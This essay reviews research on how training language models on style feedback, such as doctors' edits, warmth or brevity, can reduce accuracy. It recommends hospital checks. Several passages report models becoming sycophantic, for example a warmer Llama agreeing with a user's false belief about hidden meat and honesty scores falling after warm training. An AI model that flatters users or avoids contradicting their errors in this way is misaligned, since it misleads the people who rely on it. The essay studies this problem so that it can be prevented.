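### Why an average can suit nobody

Without the individual adjustments, a model can learn a combination that no doctor asked for. Suppose three doctors have these preferences:

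| | Layout | Length | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Prose | Brief | Abbreviated |
| Doctor B | Prose | Full | Spelled out |
| Doctor C | Bullets | Brief | Spelled out |

Two of the three doctors prefer prose, two prefer brief notes, and two prefer terms spelled out. A reward model that scores each feature separately will therefore favor brief prose with every term spelled out. All three doctors would have to edit that note, and it may suit Doctor C even less than the table shows if Doctor C likes brevity only in bullets.

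Training on pooled preferences can also overrule a majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival that a voter places below it. Suppose six doctors rank prose first, bullets second and tables last, while four rank bullets first, tables second and prose last. Prose gets 6 × 2 = 12 points and bullets get 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 14. The model learns to rank bullets first, although six of the ten doctors prefer prose. If tables were not an option, prose would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that such averaging can erase rare but important preferences.

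Separate scores avoid these problems when each note has one author. A template that the whole hospital uses still needs a single style. To choose that style, the doctors should pick between complete notes instead of voting on each feature.

### Clarity or taste?

Three writers in the 2024 study marked the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché. One of them shortened it to "The numbers stared back", and the other wrote a new image. The third writer called the phrase redundant and deleted it. Without the label, the deletion could mean that the writer dislikes similes, prefers short sentences or thought the phrase told readers something they already knew. The label suggests the last explanation, which applies to plain sentences as well as similes.

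Counting how often a phrase appears can't replace the expert's reason for editing it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, point out that repetition can be useful, as with technical terms. They suggest asking whether a stock opening helps the reader or appears regardless of the length and content of the answer.

Suppose a doctor splits a long sentence about follow-up in a discharge note. If the reason is "The family doctor could miss the blood test", the change should apply to every doctor's notes, and the hospital can check that reason by timing how long readers take to find the test in each version. If the reason is "I like short sentences", the change belongs only in this doctor's profile.

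Reasons may also help reward models learn from edits. In the 2025 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues added written comparisons of each pair of paragraphs to a Llama model's training data, and its average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%. But on new pairs from the writers' edits, accuracy rose only from 72% to 75%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the comparisons after the edits were made, so the result doesn't show what the writers' own reasons would add.

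People can also be wrong about their reasons. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people when they would want AI to draft something for them. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no effect on their choices. Predictions based on their stated priorities were right 57.7% of the time, and those based on their behavior 61.3%. The gap is small and the question wasn't about style, but a doctor could easily make a similar mistake, believing an edit makes a text clearer when it only reflects personal taste.

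A hospital could put three buttons beside each edit: "clearer for the reader", "house style" and "my preference". It could test on readers whether the "clearer" edits help, check the "house style" edits against other doctors' edits, and compare the "my preference" edits with the doctor's later notes. If readers do equally well with the original and edited versions, the edit can stay in that doctor's profile.

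## How feedback on style can reduce accuracy

An edit that only changes tone or layout seems safe to learn from, because it leaves the facts alone. But training on such edits can still make a model less accurate, in at least three ways:

- Raters may take assertive or polished writing as a sign of truth, so training on their choices rewards confident mistakes.
- The preferred style may get in the way of the facts. A brief answer has little room for qualifications, and a warm one may avoid contradicting the reader.
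- Fine-tuning on any narrow set of texts may damage other abilities, whatever style the texts are in.

The remedy depends on why accuracy fell. If a hospital's raters miss errors, it needs better fact-checking. It needs a different tone if the one it prefers discourages contradiction, but changing the tone won't help if fine-tuning itself reduces accuracy.

### Assertive writing hides errors from raters

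Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They added a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

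| Hidden instruction | Texts with errors, according to crowdworkers | Texts with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors about a third as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones, while the researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive texts (24.6% versus 12.5%). The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 50 to 60 texts each, so the difference between them could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The researchers could presumably recognize the tone they had asked for, which may have affected their checks.

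More assertive texts also got higher overall quality ratings. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, even though different people rated each. Better texts may sound more assertive, but a reward model trained on the quality ratings would learn to favor assertiveness either way. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many other ways.

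Those models are long obsolete, but the bias persists in much newer systems, including some of the five reward models that preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged one. People also still reward answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Wu and colleagues describe three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, published in *Science* in 2026, with 2,405 participants. Participants preferred and trusted assistants that took their side, although hearing this agreement made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair the relationship. These experiments tested agreement rather than assertiveness, but a model trained on such ratings would learn to agree too readily.

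### Brief answers leave less room for corrections

Suppose a user asks which country plans to send elite units to France if a certain party wins an election. The question comes from a satirical article, and no country has such a plan. A good answer has to reject the premise, which usually takes at least a sentence, while naming a country takes one word.

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used questions like this to measure the effect of asking for brevity. They gave 17 models either a neutral instruction or one such as "Answer the question briefly", in several wordings and three languages. When asked to be brief, 11 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Three of the models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged all the answers by majority vote, and the researchers reviewed about 100 judgments by hand. None of the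 models tested was a reasoning model. A model that reasons before answering might notice the false premise and still reply briefly, so the effect could be smaller in current systems.

Brevity can also help. Hakim (2026) reports in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that asking for short answers raised large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points. However, Hakim tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, all ones where large models had done worse than small ones. Large models got 40% of these right to begin with, so almost any change in the instruction would probably have raised their scores. On the reading-comprehension problems, asking for brevity didn't close the gap between large and small models at all.

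The effect of brevity on accuracy seems to depend on what is removed. In *BenchOverflow* (2026), a reminder to be concise turned some fully correct answers into partly correct ones, mainly by cutting supporting detail. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), models used supplied documents to answer 50 questions at three lengths, and the longer answers contained more claims that the documents didn't support.

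Writing a discharge note is more like this last task, because the model works from a chart. A preference for short notes might therefore reduce invented detail, but it might also teach the model to drop qualifications, such as "probable" before "pneumonia". All four studies changed the instruction or the requested length, and none trained a model on feedback that favored brevity. It is unknown how far such feedback would lead a model to leave out qualifications.

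### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the most extensive evidence on tone, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, sampled equally from six categories such as factual questions, advice and technical requests, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's answers in a warmer tone.

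An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the full rewriting prompt. In the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4o to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend, with empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. They also told it to preserve every fact and not to make the answer much longer. They compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals.

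They then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They tested each model before and after training on four sets of questions with known answers. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human ones.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative | 8.6 |
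| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.43 points, which is large given that the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract mentions rises of 10 to 30 points, more than the average on any of the four tests, so those figures presumably refer to particular models and situations.

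One warm answer shows how the errors can arise. When a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B responded that it was glad the user had asked and that many such foods can sometimes contain meat. The response was sympathetic to the user's worry but didn't correct the false claim that hidden meat is common.

The gap in error rate between warm and original models widened from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The researchers also tested for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated belief whether or not it is right. They added false beliefs to the questions, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. This increased errors in all the models, but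 the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations for the rise in errors. Warm training hardly changed scores on two standard tests, MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for arithmetic, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

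In the most important control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, emotionally neutral style and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The resulting changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and these "cold" models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition. Instructing three of the original models to be warm, without training them, also tended to increase errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

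Cold training is an imperfect control because it trains models to give concise, direct answers, which may suit factual questions well enough to hide some damage from fine-tuning. The researchers also didn't try it on the two smallest models, Llama 8B and Mistral Small. A cleaner control would be a model fine-tuned on the same conversations with their tone unchanged.

### Training on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone

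Shi, Mehreen and colleagues ran this control in October 2026 and reported it in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They rebuilt the training set from the same public source and expanded it to 15,870 conversations, in three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original answers, one used warm answers based on the earlier study's instructions, and one varied the tone by topic. They fine-tuned three models on each version: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters.

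The table gives the change from the untrained model in percentage points, so negative numbers mean worse results. MASK pressures a model to say something false and checks whether the model contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere. It also checks whether those beliefs are true.

| Test | Llama: original tone | Llama: warm | Qwen: original tone | Qwen: warm | DeepSeek: original tone | DeepSeek: warm |
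|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

On the first three tests, which measure knowledge, training on the original answers lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and training on warm answers lowered them by 5.9. On DeepSeek, the original answers lowered scores more than the warm ones in all five tests. In Llama and Qwen, the warm answers lowered TriviaQA scores by four points more than the original answers did, but the test has only 500 questions and requires an exact match, so chance or friendlier phrasing could explain the difference. The MASK results are even noisier because that test has only 125 prompts.

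Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and chatty, and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions. To check this, they assembled 4,803 examples closer to the tests, including medical, mathematical and counseling questions. One version had warm answers throughout. The other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm when correcting users, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support.

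Uniform warmth now lowered scores on the three knowledge tests by only 0.6 points on average. The better match may explain the smaller drop, but the new set was also less than a third as large, so the models changed less. Honesty scores on MASK, however, fell in all three models.

| Model | MASK before training | After uniform warmth | After tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
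| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

This table is evidence against the paper's title, which suggests that empathy doesn't reduce honesty. Uniform warmth lowered honesty by 15 points on average and did worse than matched tone every time. The experiment had no version with an unchanged tone, so some of the fall may come from fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning in general can't explain the difference between the last two columns, because both versions used the same questions. That difference might partly reflect the content of the answers, since firm answers to mistaken users teach a model to disagree as well as to use a firm tone.

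### How much of the damage comes from warmth

The reply shows that comparing a model before and after warm training can't isolate the effect of warmth, because fine-tuning itself may cause errors. The 7.43 points could include both effects. But the reply doesn't show that fine-tuning itself caused the errors in the original study, because the two studies trained their models very differently.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 1,617 conversations twice, while Shi and colleagues trained on 15,870 once. Shi and colleagues therefore used almost five times as much text, and they also doubled the learning rate. This heavier training evidently damaged general abilities, since DeepSeek lost 27 points in arithmetic. Such damage could easily hide a smaller effect of tone. Most of the models in the original study kept their arithmetic and general knowledge, and cold training did little or no harm to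 the three larger ones.

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model the studies have in common. It was also the only model that lost general knowledge in the original study, and it had no cold control. Fine-tuning may therefore explain much of the rise in errors in that model but little of the rise in GPT-4o or Llama 70B.

Shi and colleagues' tests of prompts are further evidence that warmth by itself can reduce accuracy. When the earlier study's warmth prompt replaced a plain one, Llama 8B's score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning can't have caused these drops, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. But the same prompt raised Llama's arithmetic score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a weak model benefits from any detailed instruction.

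The reply offers less evidence about the situations in which warmth did the most harm. Its sycophancy test used opinion questions rather than false statements about facts. It added emotional sentences to factual questions, but only for models trained on the smaller, matched set. With those sentences added, TriviaQA scores fell by 5 points for the warm Llama and 4 for the untrained one, and by 1 point for the warm DeepSeek model and 4 for the untrained one. So warm training didn't make these small models noticeably more sensitive to emotion, contrary to the original study's finding on sadness.

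Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can make small models less accurate without any change in tone. Warmth probably reduces accuracy further, especially when the right answer contradicts the user. Nobody knows how much of the 7.43 points each accounts for. An experiment could find out by training larger models on the original, neutrally reworded, warm and cold versions of the same answers, then asking them questions with sadness and false beliefs added. The neutral version is needed because a rewriting model may improve or damage an answer in ways unrelated to tone.

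### Matching the tone to the task

If uniform warmth makes a model less likely to contradict users, one remedy is to use warmth only where it helps. Shi and colleagues tried this with a prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in emotional conversations and direct about facts. The model scored 75% on TriviaQA with this prompt, compared with 62% when it was told to be warm all the time. But its empathy score in counseling was 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 with the plain prompt, so it seems to have been less warm even where warmth was appropriate.

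Training had a similar drawback. When the researchers varied the tone of the 15,870 conversations by topic, MASK honesty rose in all three models, to about 70%, but average empathy in counseling was 3.3, compared with 4.3 after training with uniform warmth. Varying the tone made no difference on the three knowledge tests, where scores fell by an average of 5.8 points, as we would expect if fine-tuning itself caused those losses.

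Real requests are harder to sort than these datasets, where every example from one source had the same tone. A frightened relative who asks whether a patient can stop antibiotics early needs both reassurance and a clear no. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who disagree warmly, such as skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this. A hospital could vary the tone from sentence to sentence. If a doctor comments "be kinder" on a letter to a family, that should change the wording of the bad news but not the instructions about medication.

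### Scoring facts and style separately

A single score lets good style make up for bad facts. Suppose a hospital adds the share of facts that are right to a style score between 0 and 1:

| Note | Facts right | Style | Sum | Style counts only if every fact is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 10 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Polished, with the wrong dose | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

When the scores are summed, training favors the polished note with the wrong dose. The rule in the last column prevents this, but it also encourages the model to include fewer facts, since each added fact could be wrong. To counter this, the hospital would have to count important omissions as errors.

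A model can become less accurate even when accuracy is part of its reward. In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters more empathetic. Another model supplied the reward by rating accuracy and several other qualities, but it didn't compare responses with a correct answer. The trained model's score for empathy in counseling rose from 3.6 to 3.9, while its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its MASK honesty score fell from 26% to 20%. This was one run without a control, so it can't show whether the reward for empathy caused the losses.

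Asking the same raters a separate question about accuracy isn't enough either. The crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment were asked separately about factual errors, and the tone still misled them. In another part of that study, Hosking and colleagues showed people answers to a different request. The raters marked these as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of an answer evidently affected their judgment of its facts.

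A hospital should therefore have someone check the facts against the chart without scoring the style. It could also give the checker a plain list of the note's claims, which removes most of the tone. None of these studies tested such a list, but it directly addresses the problem the crowdworkers had.

### Checking facts before and after style training

The training texts need checking first, because a rewrite meant to change only the style may also change the content. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models shifted the meaning of people's essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of their 3,667 rewritten answers with the originals. Even if all 50 preserved the original content, up to 6% of the rest could have changed it.

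Automatic measures of similarity are a poor substitute for reading. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that a program can compare them. The test compared each original text with a faithful rewrite in another style and with a near-copy that had one fact changed, such as "magnesium" to "beryllium". The model rated the near-copy as more similar in 99.58% of 8,327 cases, and still did so about 71% of the time after training for this task. The rewrites averaged five times the length of the originals, which made the test unusually hard.

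The same problem would arise with the discharge note, because a bulleted note with the wrong dose, 750 mg, looks more like the bulleted original with 500 mg than a correct note in prose does. A program that extracts the doses, dates and diagnoses from both versions and compares each one would be safer, as long as it also compares words that express uncertainty, such as "probable".

The hospital should then test the model itself. It could fine-tune one copy on notes with all the doctor's edits and another on the same notes with the stylistic edits reverted, much as *Actionable Feedback* reverts ungrounded edits, and compare both with the original model. If both copies make more errors than the original, the cause is probably fine-tuning itself, but if only the first does, the cause is probably the stylistic edits.

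MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed in most of the warm models, so general tests can miss the damage. The hospital's test should include cases where the right answer contradicts what someone has said, such as a request that states the wrong dose or a worried relative's account that conflicts with the chart. The hospital would need about 1,100 notes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 25%, or fewer if every model drafts notes from the same charts.
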